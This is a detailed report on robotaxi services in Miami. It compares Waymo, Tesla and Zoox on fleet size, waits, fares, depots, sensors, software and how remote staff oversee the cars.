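When public rides began, a Waymo spokesperson told TTNews that the company had fewer than 100 cars, but declined to be more precise. Waymo's opening announcement gave no number, as Dahlberg (2026) pointed out at the time. The spokesperson's figure is an upper limit for the first weeks, and the real number may have been much lower.

Waymo does not appear to have published a Miami count since, although it has opened the service to everyone and expanded the zone to two and a half times its earlier size. Ridership gives a rough estimate of the fleet. Even if each of the 150,000 early riders that Waymo reported for Miami and Orlando rode only once, they took about 1,800 trips a day over the 12 weeks before the full opening. At 20 trips per car per day, which is a fast pace on surface streets, that would have taken about 90 cars across the two cities. Many people presumably rode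 more than once, so the combined fleet was probably over 100 cars by spring. It is unclear how many of those were in Miami.

### Tesla's fleet

Tesla had only two cars in service in Miami on launch day, according to the best count, which comes from the trade newsletter The Road to Autonomy. Its *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxi Miami Field Report* describes almost a dozen rides its staff took over two days. The riders based their count on the license plates the app shows when it assigns a car.

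Tesla's active fleet was apparently two cars, but it had many more parked nearby. Two days after the launch, the same visitors found roughly a dozen Model Y robotaxis and a couple of dozen Cybercabs in a lot on the edge of Miami International Airport. The Cybercabs had Florida plates but were not yet carrying passengers anywhere in the state.

A week after Tesla's Miami launch, observers had spotted only a few cars and the company had not said how many there were, according to CleanTechnica's *How Many Tesla Robotaxis Are In Miami?* (2026). Robotaxi Tracker, a website where volunteers pool their sightings, did not yet list the city when CleanTechnica's editor checked.

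No later count for Miami seems to be public. The fleet has probably grown, since Tesla has enlarged the zone several times over, and it should grow again if the Cybercab joins the service on 10 December. *Tesla Cybercab* (Schock, 2026) relays a report that three truckloads of Cybercabs with Robotaxi stickers were photographed in River Ranch in central Florida shortly before 2 December. This is weak evidence that Cybercabs are headed for Miami, because Tesla also plans to open in Orlando and Tampa.

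### How volunteers count Tesla's cars

The count of Tesla's cars relies mostly on reports from riders. When a rider reports a car's license plate, the volunteers check whether they have seen it before and, if not, add the car to the total. Robotaxi Tracker has a phone app that can upload a rider's trips automatically.

This method counts every different car ever seen, so the total can be well above the number working on a given day. A car that Tesla has withdrawn stays in the total unless someone removes it, and a car that moves from Houston to Miami could count in both cities. The method also misses any car that no contributor has ridden in, which is a bigger problem in a new city because few riders there know about the tracker.

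Ethan McKanna, an engineering student at Texas A&M University, found a way to measure availability as well. He worked out how Tesla's app requests a waiting time before a booking, then wrote a program that made the same request every five minutes from about ten points in Austin. The program recorded a car as available at a point if the app offered a time, and no car if it showed a "high service demand" message or an error.

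Landymore reported in *The Number of Robotaxis Tesla Is Actually Running Will Make You Snort* (2025) that volunteers had identified 32 different cars in Austin, but waiting times suggested that fewer than ten were giving rides at once. McKanna called the estimate of fewer than ten a best guess. It was consistent with the experience of getting the same car repeatedly.

Texas now requires companies to register their driverless cars with the state, which makes it possible to check such estimates. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) reported that the first figures, in May 2026, showed 42 Teslas and 577 Waymos. Electrek had put Tesla's fleet in Austin alone at roughly 44, and city officials there said about 50. The official figure also covered Dallas and Houston, so these estimates were close but a little high.

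By November the error was in the opposite direction. Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Tesla had added 285 of those cars on 26 November, three days before the article appeared, so riders had had little time to log them. Excluding that batch, about 300 registered cars were still unlogged. Some may have been waiting in lots like the one in Miami, and others may have been carrying passengers who did not use the tracker.

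Florida has no comparable list, so for Miami the plates that riders happen to see are still the main evidence.

### Cars per square mile

Dividing the number of cars by the area of the zone gives a rough idea of how far away the nearest car is likely to be. The table shows the result for Miami and, for comparison, two of Tesla's Texas cities. It omits Zoox, which has published neither number.

| Service | Cars | Zone (square miles) | Cars per square mile |
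|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Miami, January 2026 | Fewer than 100 | 60 | Less than 1.7 |
| Waymo, Miami, July 2026, if the fleet had not grown | Fewer than 100 | 150 | Less than 0.7 |
| Tesla, Miami, launch day | 2 | 10 to 14 | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| Tesla, Houston, April 2026 | 2 | About 25 | 0.08 |
| Tesla, Austin, mid-2026 | About 20 | 245 | 0.08 |

Waymo would have needed about 250 cars in July to match its January ceiling of 1.7 cars per square mile. It probably had more than 100 by then, so the table's second row is likely too low. Part of Waymo's zone is also water, so its density on land is higher than the table shows.

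Tesla's Miami zone now covers 50 to 59 square miles. Seven to twelve cars would be enough to match the number of cars per square mile at launch, which was very low.

### Why a larger zone means a longer wait

If idle cars are scattered at random, with *d* per square mile, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is 1/(2√*d*) miles. That is about 0.4 miles at 1.7 idle cars per square mile and about 1.8 miles at 0.08. If a company spreads the same cars over two and a half times the area, as in the table's second row, the distance grows by a factor of √2.5, or nearly 60%.

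A car could cover most of these distances in a few minutes, but real waits are longer because many of the cars are busy. If nine out of ten Waymos in the original zone were carrying or fetching someone, the average distance to a free one would rise from 0.4 to 1.2 miles. If all of them were busy, the next rider would wait for another rider's trip to end.

The length of trips matters as much as the number of cars. If each job takes half an hour, including the drive to the pickup, 80 cars can complete at most 160 trips an hour. If each job takes 82 minutes, they can complete only about 59. A larger zone makes jobs longer because it allows longer trips and lengthens the empty drive to each pickup.

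Tesla's launch day in Miami was an extreme case. Two cars that spend half an hour on each trip can serve four trips an hour, so a few people ordering at once would have been enough to overwhelm the service. The Road to Autonomy's team got several "high service demand" messages and cancellations before its first ride, from the Biltmore Hotel in Coral Gables. Landymore suggests that this message often means there are very few cars, even when few people want one.

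Weather can also make cars unavailable. The Road to Autonomy's team blamed one of the cancellations on a lightning storm, since Waymo's service went offline at the same moment. The team found that even after a car came, it nearly always displayed an error message that it could not start the ride, and the passengers had to contact support before it would leave.

Average waits understate shortages like this one and the one in Austin, because they leave out people who could not book at all.

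Waymo could limit the problem in Miami by rationing invitations, but only until April.

### The Miami Herald's test ride

The most detailed public record of a Waymo trip in Miami is the Miami Herald's *We're on our first driverless ride in Miami. See how it goes* (2026). At 11:11 a.m. on Wednesday, 25 February, the reporters Catherine Odom and Michael Butler ordered a car from an office park near the airport to Brickell City Centre, a shopping complex in the business district. The car arrived 26 minutes later, the ride took 56 minutes, and the fare was $30.88.

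An Uber would have arrived in two to three minutes and taken about 20 minutes to get there, for nearly $10 less.

Before the trip back, the reporters compared the two services again. Waymo quoted $31.14 and Uber quoted $21.95, and Waymo's estimated trip was about 37 minutes longer. They took the Uber, which came within a few minutes, and the drive took 20 minutes. The driver nearly hit another car on I-95 and later ran up onto a curb.

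Most of the difference in driving time came from the route. Waymo did not yet carry Miami passengers on highways, so its car went south on Northwest 57th Avenue, east on Southwest Eighth Street and then north on U.S. 1. The Uber used I-95 and the Dolphin Expressway. The Waymo also stopped for about three minutes while trying to merge into a turn lane, which was less than a tenth of the extra time.

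The slow route also cost Waymo money. If the car spent the whole 26 minutes driving to the pickup, the trip occupied it for 82 minutes and brought in about $23 an hour. The Uber back to the office earned $21.95 in roughly 25 minutes, or more than $50 an hour before Uber and the driver split it. A robotaxi has no driver to pay, but it needs to complete more than one trip every 80 minutes to cover its costs and keep other riders' waits down.

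### How far one ride can be trusted

The driving time is the test result most likely to apply to other riders. Any Waymo travelling between those two places at that time of day would have had to use surface streets, and Google Maps also estimated about 20 minutes for the highway route. In a later article, Butler (2026) put the normal drive at about 25 minutes, which would still make the Waymo trip half an hour longer. Waymo briefly used the highways but had stopped by July, so a rider then would have been driven on the same slow streets.

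The 26-minute wait is much less certain, because it depended on where the free cars were at 11:11 a.m. on one Wednesday, when Waymo was still inviting riders in batches. Ten minutes later, a car might have been much closer. The test does show that a wait that long could happen on an ordinary weekday morning, outside rush hour.

The evidence for the price gap is slightly better because the reporters got quotes in both directions, and Waymo cost $9 to $10 more each time. But the quotes were all for the same route on the same day, and ride-hailing prices change with demand.

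A test in Orlando had a different result. On the day Waymo opened to everyone there, a reporter for WKMG (2026), a local television station, took a Waymo out and returned to the Icon Park entertainment complex by Uber. The Uber cost $8.98, and the Waymo ride was close to it in price and travel time. The trip was much cheaper than the one in the other test and presumably shorter, so Waymo's avoidance of highways may have made little difference. Neither city's test can represent Florida as a whole.

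Waymo's waits in Los Angeles suggest that the Herald's experience was bad but not extraordinary. A reporter who used the service there in 2025 waited up to 21 minutes, though usually less. Axios' *What it's like to ride in a Waymo robotaxi* (2025) attributed the longer waits to the still-small fleet.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of waits or fares in Miami. It would not be hard to make one with a program like McKanna's that requested a quote from each service at the same places every few minutes for a month. Until someone does, it makes sense for riders to compare the Waymo and Uber apps before ordering.

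### What each service charges

Waymo has charged its Miami passengers since the first public rides in January. Like Uber, it shows the price before the rider books. The Herald's comparison overstates the gap between Waymo and Uber fares for people who tip, because a Waymo has no driver to tip. A 20% tip on the $21.95 Uber fare would have added $4.39, nearly half the difference.

Riders may also have to walk a little because the Waymo app offers a choice of pickup and drop-off points that are not always at the door, according to WKMG. The car carrying the Herald's reporters stopped in the street near the shopping center and blocked traffic while they got out.

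Tesla's fare in Miami is unclear. The Road to Autonomy's account of its Miami rides does not give a price. Tesla charged a flat $4.20 when it opened in Austin in June 2025, according to *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* (Condon, 2025). That was an opening price in another city a year earlier, so it is weak evidence of the Miami fare.

A low flat fare would also lengthen waits, because it attracts more riders than two cars can carry and doesn't rise at busy times to discourage some of them. Tesla could afford to charge almost nothing in July, since two cars would have earned very little at any price.

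Zoox does not appear to carry the public in Miami, so it charges no fares there. It could not have charged before July 31, when its federal exemption for paid rides took effect.

### Depots and the work behind a fleet

A robotaxi cannot pick anyone up while it is charging or waiting for a cleaner. If each car spends three hours a day on charging, cleaning and the drive to and from the depot, a fleet of 80 has only 70 cars available on average. A company can shorten waits without buying more cars by running its depots well.

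In Miami, Moove handles Waymo's fleet operations, facilities and charging. Uber has invested in Moove, although Uber competes with Waymo for riders in the city. Waymo and Moove first tried this arrangement in Phoenix, where Moove was to take over the same work, according to Waymo's announcement of its Miami plans (Waymo, 2024).

Moove leased a site near Miami International Airport. It has a 22,000-square-foot building on 1.8 acres, with 62 spaces where Jaguars can park and charge, according to the permit filings described in The Road to Autonomy's *Waymo in Miami* (2026). Staff there can clean the cars, replace tires, align wheels, and run diagnostics on the software and sensors.

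The depot was unfinished when public rides began in January. The newsletter predicted a March opening, but its writers found the depot still under construction when they returned for Tesla's launch in July. In the meantime, Waymo must have charged and cleaned its cars at another site or in the finished part of this one.

The depot's 62 spaces can serve more than 62 cars, because the service runs around the clock and the cars can take turns. But Waymo would need 250 cars to restore its January density, four times the number of spaces. It would probably need more depots by then, and their location would matter as much as their size. A car returning from Miami Beach to the airport area crosses the bay and much of the city without a passenger, then makes the same empty trip back.

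The Road to Autonomy suggested more depots in Miami Gardens, for events at Hard Rock Stadium, and in South Beach. It also raised the possibility of small charging sites in districts such as Wynwood and Coconut Grove. Land in those places is presumably harder to find than near the airport, so Waymo has to weigh higher rents against fewer miles driven without passengers.

The newsletter also argued that Waymo should consider doing this work itself, because its partners could not build as quickly as it wanted to expand. The six-month wait for the Miami depot supports this somewhat, though it is hard to say how much because permits and construction can delay any company. Using a contractor also spares Waymo from hiring cleaners and mechanics in every new city.

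Tesla's lot is in the same part of town, about two miles from the main airport entrance and three miles from Moove's depot. The location was convenient for Tesla's July service zone in the western suburbs. Since November, Tesla's cars have also served downtown and Brickell, so some now drive farther without passengers at the start and end of a shift.

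## How each car senses the road and decides what to do

Waymo and Zoox combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. Tesla's cars in Miami drive using only cameras. Cameras are cheap, and Tesla already has them on millions of cars, but a downpour or a low sun can affect several cameras at once. No published test seems to have compared the three robotaxis under the same conditions, so arguments about which sensors are better rely mostly on physics, narrower tests and the companies' own claims.

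### One moment in traffic

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 30 mph on a wet Miami street at dusk. Forty meters ahead, a cyclist is about to swing out around a parked delivery van. The driving system collects measurements from its sensors and works out exactly where the car is. It has to recognize the van and the cyclist, and predict that the cyclist will move into the lane. Then it chooses a path, perhaps slowing to let the cyclist pass the van first, and sends commands to the motor, brakes and steering. It repeats this many times a second.

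The car covers about 13 meters per second. If the system takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 5 meters per second squared, which is firm for a wet road, the car stops after about 25 meters, with 15 meters to spare. At 65 mph it would need about 100 meters, so long-range sensing matters much more on a highway.

A robotaxi can detect another road user and still make a bad decision. In April 2024, a motorcycle riding between lanes hit the back of a Zoox test car in San Francisco. According to a document published by NHTSA, Zoox's software had wrongly predicted a collision and braked harder than necessary.

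### How the sensors measure distance and speed

A camera records the brightness and color of light. It can show whether a traffic light is red, which lidar and radar cannot, but a single image does not directly record distance. For example, a child half as tall as an adult and half as far away takes up the same height in the picture.

Software has to infer distance from clues such as where a person's feet meet the road or how far an object shifts in the image as the car moves. When it uses the shift, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so an error of half a meter at 20 meters becomes about 8 meters at 80. Neural networks can reduce these errors by learning what objects usually look like at different distances, but they may do worse with unfamiliar objects.

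Lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time for the round trip. An echo from the cyclist 40 meters away returns in about 0.27 microseconds, and one from 200 meters away returns in about 1.3 microseconds. To place an object to within 10 centimeters, the sensor has to time the echo with an error of less than a billionth of a second.

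Many such pulses produce a three-dimensional map of points. The map can show that something solid is in the lane even if the software cannot identify it.

Radar also measures distance, and it uses the Doppler effect to measure speed. Radio waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency. The change is 2*vf*/*c*, where *v* is the speed of approach, *f* is the original frequency and *c* is the speed of light. For a typical car radar at 77 gigahertz and an object approaching at 10 meters per second, the change is about 5,100 hertz. Radar measures this speed at once, whereas a camera system has to compare several images.

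The Doppler effect shows only movement toward or away from the sensor, so a cyclist crossing directly in front of the car produces almost no frequency shift. Radar also gives a much coarser picture than lidar because its waves are thousands of times longer.

### Rain, glare, darkness and spray

Miami's weather affects the sensors in different ways.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
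| Heavy rain | Drops blur the lens, and distant objects fade | Drops scatter the pulses and weaken distant echoes | Much less affected, though its range can shrink |
| Sun glare | Bright light can wash out part of the image | Usually works, with some added noise | Unaffected |
| Darkness | Needs headlights or street lamps | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Spray from other vehicles | Spray hides vehicles and lane markings | Spray can return echoes like those of a solid object | Much less affected |

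At night or in glare, lidar can make up for most of what the cameras lose. A downpour is harder to handle because it weakens both the cameras and lidar. Radar still works, but it cannot detect the color of a traffic light or find a painted lane line, so the car may have to slow down or stop.

The cars also need clean sensors. Waymo's Jaguars have wipers and nozzles that clear the sensors in heavy rain (Waymo, 2020). Tesla has added a rear-camera washer to its robotaxis.

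When Waymo opened to Miami riders in January, it said its technology could handle both the midday sun and sudden tropical downpours. But the service went offline during a lightning storm that The Road to Autonomy's team encountered in July, so riders cannot count on a Waymo in every storm. The interruption does not show that the sensors failed, because a company may suspend service for other reasons.

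### Three very different vehicles

The Jaguars use Waymo's fifth-generation hardware. One lidar covers every direction and can detect objects more than 300 meters away. Four others around the sides cover the area close to the car. The long-range cameras can identify pedestrians and stop signs at more than 500 meters, according to Waymo (2020). The car also has microphones to detect sirens.

Electrek counts 29 cameras and five lidars on the Jaguar. Waymo's newer system has 23 cameras, lidars and radars in total, which Electrek calls a 42% reduction, so the Jaguar must have about 40, probably including six radars. Another Electrek article says Waymo also reduced the number of radars, which does not fit those totals.

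| | Waymo Jaguar | Tesla Model Y | Zoox robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 8 outside the car | No official count |
| Lidars | 5 | None | No official count |
| Radars | Probably 6 | None for driving | No official count |
| Steering wheel and pedals | Yes | Yes | No |

The newer system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Waymo, 2024). The first vehicle to use it is the Ojai, an electric van built by Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Waymo (2026) said the system needs fewer cameras because each one has a 17-megapixel sensor. The company also said it had improved the lidar's performance in heavy road spray, which would be useful in Miami.

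But the Ojai does not appear to have reached Miami's riders. Washenko's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026) reported that Waymo opened it to everyone in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August. Waymo had about 300 Ojais and planned to add Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego next, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Waymo also plans to put the system in Hyundai's Ioniq 5, but that car does not appear to be in its Miami service either.

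Tesla's robotaxi is close to the Model Y sold to the public. Tesla's manual for the current Model Y lists eight exterior cameras: two behind the windshield, one in each door pillar, one on each front fender, and one each at the front and rear. The robotaxis use Tesla's standard AI4 computer. Apart from a camera washer, the main addition is a communications module on the rear window, according to IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026). Before the Austin launch, Musk said the robotaxi version would be able to hear sirens, Fortune reported.

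Zoox's vehicle has motors at both ends and can travel at up to 75 mph in either direction, so it can leave a narrow street the way it came without turning around. All four wheels steer, which gives it a turning circle of 8.4 meters, and the body is only 3.63 meters long.

Its sensors sit at the four corners. Each corner has a 270-degree view, according to Axios' *Zoox unveils a modern stagecoach for the driverless era*, so overlapping views let one corner cover part of what another misses. Zoox's *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025) puts the range at more than 150 meters in every direction. That is well below the range Waymo gives for the Jaguar, but it would be enough to stop from 65 mph under the braking assumptions above.

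Zoox's brochure does not include the number of sensors on the vehicle. *Zoox Autonomous Vehicle Technology Stack*, an unofficial compilation by kvynlim, lists about 28 ordinary cameras, as well as thermal cameras that detect the heat of people and animals. The camera count is weakly supported without confirmation from Zoox.

### From sensor data to a driving decision

Zoox divides the work among five software functions: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. They correspond closely to the steps in the cyclist example. Engineers can examine the data passed between these functions, so if the vehicle brakes for no apparent reason, they can check whether the perception software detected an object that was not there or the prediction software predicted the wrong path for a real one.

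A separate collision checker has its own perception software and algorithms. It can reject a path that the main system has planned (The Next Web, 2026). This helps only if the checker does not make the same mistake. Both depend on the vehicle's sensors, so thick mud over one corner could affect both.

Zoox's vehicle has no controls for a safety driver, so the company relied more on simulation and analysis than Waymo did, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Zoox estimated the total risk from hardware, software and operations, then compared that estimate with results from a small fleet. Its vehicles have now driven about 3 million miles, which provides plenty of data for checking the estimated risk of common problems but very little for fatal crashes.

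Waymo relies more openly on detailed maps. According to Automotive Dive, the system matches a custom map to live sensor data to find the car's precise location. Satellite positioning alone can be off by several meters among tall buildings, which is enough to place a car in the wrong lane in Brickell. The map also shows where lanes and stop lines should be, which helps when rain may hide them. Keeping the map current takes work, and the system has to detect when construction has made it wrong.

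In December 2025 Waymo described the large AI model behind its driving software. One part quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. Another, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare and complicated scenes. The model uses both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path, and a separate layer checks that path. Waymo uses the large model to train smaller ones that run in the car. Waymo's software also relies heavily on machine learning, but it has more checks outside the main model than a pure end-to-end system would.

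Tesla uses an end-to-end network, which turns camera images into driving commands. The network learns from examples of driving rather than from rules that engineers write for each situation. In the cyclist example, it might respond to a glance over the shoulder that a system with separate functions would discard before planning. But engineers may find it harder to tell why the network made a mistake, or to be sure that retraining has fixed it without causing another.

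Tesla designed FSD to drive without maps as detailed as Waymo's. That should make it easier to enter a new city, although Tesla opened in Miami with a much smaller zone than Waymo's. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that FSD has begun to learn from the routes other Teslas take at the start and end of a trip. This could help a robotaxi find the right hotel driveway, but locating the car within its lane is a separate task.

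### If the steering, brakes or computer fail

A driverless car needs backup equipment to stop safely after a failure, because remote staff may not be able to help in time.

Zoox designed its vehicle to keep working after some failures. According to EVMagz, it has two batteries and backup steering and braking. If one battery or power converter fails, the vehicle can pull over, turn on its hazard lights and open the doors. The onboard computer also has backups.

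Waymo's safety reports describe backup steering and braking, and a second computer that can stop the car. Robots in Life's *Waymo One (Jaguar I-PACE) by Waymo*, a weaker source, lists these backups for the Jaguar specifically.

Tesla's backups are less clear. In 2019 the company said its new driving computer had two processors so that the car could keep driving if one failed. The robotaxis use a later computer and much larger software, and it is unclear whether one processor could run that software alone. The robotaxi's similarity to the consumer Model Y saves money, but the consumer car can rely on a driver to take over.

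### The argument over cameras alone

Tesla removed radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in North America in 2021. Musk argues that people drive with their eyes, so a computer with good enough software should be able to drive with cameras. In August 2025 he wrote on X that lidar and radar make cars less safe, because when sensors disagree, it may be unclear which one the software should rely on.

Sensors can disagree. If radar indicates an obstacle but the camera shows an empty road, the system has to either brake, possibly for nothing, or keep going and risk a collision. A car that brakes whenever any sensor indicates an obstacle will miss fewer hazards but have more false alarms, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash.

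But disagreement between sensors is also useful information. The software can give the camera less weight in glare and lidar less weight in spray, or slow the car until the sensors agree. If only one camera covers an area and it is wrong, the system may get no warning. Tesla's experience with radar is weak evidence against Waymo's newer imaging radar, because the radar Tesla gave up was much cruder. Imaging radar can pick out stopped objects that traditional car radar handles poorly.

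Adding lidar to cameras helps most when the two fail independently. Suppose each misses a certain hazard once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors will miss the hazard together once in a million encounters. But if one in ten of the camera misses happens in rain so heavy that lidar fails as well, both will miss it about once in 10,000. That is a tenth as often as cameras alone would miss it, but a hundred times as often as if the misses were unrelated.

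More sensors also cannot correct software that misinterprets a scene. In July 2026, Zoox recalled the software on 105 robotaxis, which had cameras, lidar and radar, because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to an NHTSA notice.

Cost is a better reason to limit sensing hardware in cars that people buy than in robotaxis. Electrek reports that Waymo aims to spend less than $20,000 per vehicle on its newer hardware. Over five years, $20,000 comes to about 55 cents a trip at 20 trips a day, or $1.10 at 10 trips a day, which is a small part of the $30.88 fare in the Miami Herald's test. Tesla would find it much harder to justify adding even a few thousand dollars of equipment to every Model Y, since most of them will never work as taxis.

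Tesla's supply of driving data is a stronger advantage. According to Axios, 9 million Teslas are on the road, and Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Its cars encounter strange objects and rare maneuvers that a few thousand robotaxis might take years to encounter. Tesla can use these examples to train the network, but training cannot help it detect a cyclist whom a blocked lens did not record.

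The public tests are too narrow to settle whether robotaxis need lidar. In March 2025 the YouTube presenter Mark Rober tested a Model Y on Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance software. The car hit a child-sized dummy in thick fog and again in heavy artificial rain. A Lexus with equipment from the lidar maker Luminar stopped both times. The test shows that lidar can help in conditions where one camera system fails, but it did not include FSD or the version of it used in Tesla's robotaxis.

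Academic benchmarks have a different weakness. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, the best camera-and-lidar methods still located objects more accurately in 2025 than the best camera-only methods. But the labelers used lidar to mark where objects were, so the benchmark rewards the kind of precision lidar provides, even though a car may not need to know a pedestrian's position to the centimeter to stop in time.

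Comparing Waymo's crash rate with Tesla's cannot isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also use different software and maps and drive on different streets. A more useful test would run the same driving software with and without lidar through thousands of recorded Miami storms and count how often each version missed a hazard or braked unnecessarily. Waymo presumably has recordings that would allow a similar test.

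Based on physics alone, Waymo and Zoox have chosen safer sensors for Miami than Tesla has. Using only cameras may still prove safe enough, particularly if Tesla stops its cars in bad weather, but Tesla has not published the evidence needed to show that it already is.

### The rewritten FSD v15

Tesla's robotaxis ran FSD v14.3 in April 2026, when Musk delayed large-scale expansion until v15 was ready, according to Tesla North's *Tesla to Delay Large-Scale Robotaxi Expansion Until FSD 15 Software Release* (2026). Musk described v15 as a complete overhaul of the software architecture that would run on the existing AI4 computer, according to a transcript from Equibles. Its neural network was to be about ten times larger.

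In July, less than three weeks after the Miami launch, Elluswamy said on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call that the working fleet already ran early versions. IT之家 reported that these included about 40% of the planned improvements. Tesla also opened in Orlando and Tampa that month, without waiting for the finished software. Its total driverless mileage rose from about 380,000 at the time of the call to nearly 2 million by the end of September.

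Tesla released v15 to the first ordinary customers on 21 November and planned a wider release in December. According to *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026), it at first appeared to be available only on newer Model Ys in the United States and Canada. Tesla says the software is better at recognizing debris and small animals, and should avoid deep standing water. Avoiding deep water could matter during Miami's summer floods.

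Tesla built v15 around a new vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets camera images. The company trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and says it brought a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, when a human has to step in to prevent something serious. But Tesla has not published the old rate, the new rate or the conditions in which it measured them.

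*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reported Electrek's estimate that the claimed 25-fold improvement would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions. If that estimate were right for robotaxis, a fleet of 100 cars each driving 150 miles a day would have one critical intervention about every three days. Not all of these events would lead to a crash without a human, and robotaxis drive in smaller, more familiar areas than customers do. Even so, the improvement would not by itself show that the cars are ready to drive without anyone aboard.

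Musk says the robotaxis run the same v15 software as customers' cars (Schock, 2026, *FSD 15 ist da*). The release notes do not mention driverless use, and private owners still have to supervise the system. In October, Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* that Tesla hopes to let the first private owners add their Model Ys to the fleet in the second quarter of 2027. Tesla had not yet explained what owners would earn or who would insure the cars.

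## Who watches the cars

In July 2026, Waymo and Tesla carried public passengers in Miami with no employee in the car. Waymo's remote staff can give advice to a car in trouble, and Tesla's may also drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph. Zoox has used safety drivers in its Toyota test cars. Its own vehicle has no controls for anyone aboard, and the company told Congress that its remote staff cannot drive it either.

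### From the driver's seat to the control room

The table lists six forms of human oversight, from the closest to the most distant. The times are approximate and assume an alert person.

| Form | What the person can do | How quickly | If the data link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Steer, brake and accelerate | About a second | Nothing changes |
| Safety monitor | Stop the car | About a second | Nothing changes, if the stop control is in the car |
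| Following car | Watch from behind and reach the robotaxi once it stops | Up to a few minutes | Staff can still see the robotaxi |
| Remote driving | Steer and control the speed | A second or more, including the delay in the link | The car has to stop by itself |
| Remote assistance | Answer a question or suggest a path | Several seconds | The car drives on or pulls over |
| Fleet monitoring | Notice stuck cars, call in more staff or take cars out of service | Minutes | Staff lose sight of the car |

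A safety driver can correct almost any mistake but has to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. A monitor in the passenger seat can stop the car but cannot easily steer it around an obstacle. This is a drawback on a highway, where stopping can be dangerous. It is unclear whether the staff in Tesla's following cars could also make the robotaxi brake.

Remote driving depends most on the data link, because the video has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. If each trip takes 150 milliseconds and the operator needs a second to react, a car going 10 mph travels almost 6 meters before it responds, and a car going 30 mph travels more than 17 meters.

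With remote assistance, the car keeps control while it waits for an answer, so a slow response usually causes a delay rather than a safety risk. Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026) describes a Tesla in Dallas that failed four times to make a left turn opposite a freeway ramp with "do not enter" signs. The passenger, a reporter, explained the problem to a remote attendant, and the car soon made the turn. The attendant may have suggested a path, taken control or done nothing.

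### What the companies told Congress

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Tesla, Waymo and Zoox replied, as did others including the driverless-truck developer Aurora (2026). Markey's office sent follow-up questions and set out the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| | Tesla | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff on duty | Not disclosed | About 70 worldwide | Not disclosed |
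| Where they work | Austin and Palo Alto | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Several centers in the United States |
| Delay in the link | Not disclosed | Typically 150 milliseconds one way from the US, 250 from abroad | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Can they drive the car? | Yes, at up to 10 mph | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool | No |
| If the link fails | Not explained | The car finds a place to pull over | The car can pull over by itself |

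Tesla told Markey that its staff help only when the car signals for help or a rider asks for it. They can talk to riders, unlock the doors, restart the car's systems, change its destination or move it a short distance. As a last resort, they can drive the car directly so that Tesla doesn't have to send someone to move it. They may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less.

When a Waymo car sends a question, the next available agent with the right training answers it, on average within seconds. Agents do not watch particular cars. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. The car usually resolves the question itself before the agent answers, and it can reject the agent's advice.

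The 2 mph tool is for a car that has stopped in traffic on a high-speed road. Specially trained staff can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at fixed steering angles. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

Zoox calls its remote staff tacticians. They can see what the vehicle's system detects and plans to do, and can suggest a path. If too many vehicles need help at once, Zoox can bring in more tacticians, move the work to another center or make fewer vehicles available to riders.

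Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. About half its agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driver's license, not an American one. Markey's office objected to both the slower link and the foreign licenses. The link's extra tenth of a second matters little when an answer takes several seconds. The licenses are a more serious concern, because an agent who misunderstands an American traffic rule will give bad advice however fast the link is. Waymo says it trains these agents on local road rules and leaves collisions and other emergencies to staff in the United States.

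Waymo presumably considers its overseas agents exempt from Florida's location and license rules for remote operators, because they do not drive the cars. It did not tell Markey which centers serve Miami.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its system drives, since the cars resolve most requests on their own, and that the figures would help competitors. But Senator Edward J. Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's plan, a figure that would exclude requests the cars resolved themselves. His office later announced that he wanted NHTSA to investigate and was working on a bill to restrict the use of remote operators.

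### When remote help causes the mistake

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, according to a National Transportation Safety Board investigation cited by Markey's office. The car's own checks did not catch the error. Such checks may be better at rejecting a path that would hit something than at catching a remote agent's mistake about what is happening on the road.

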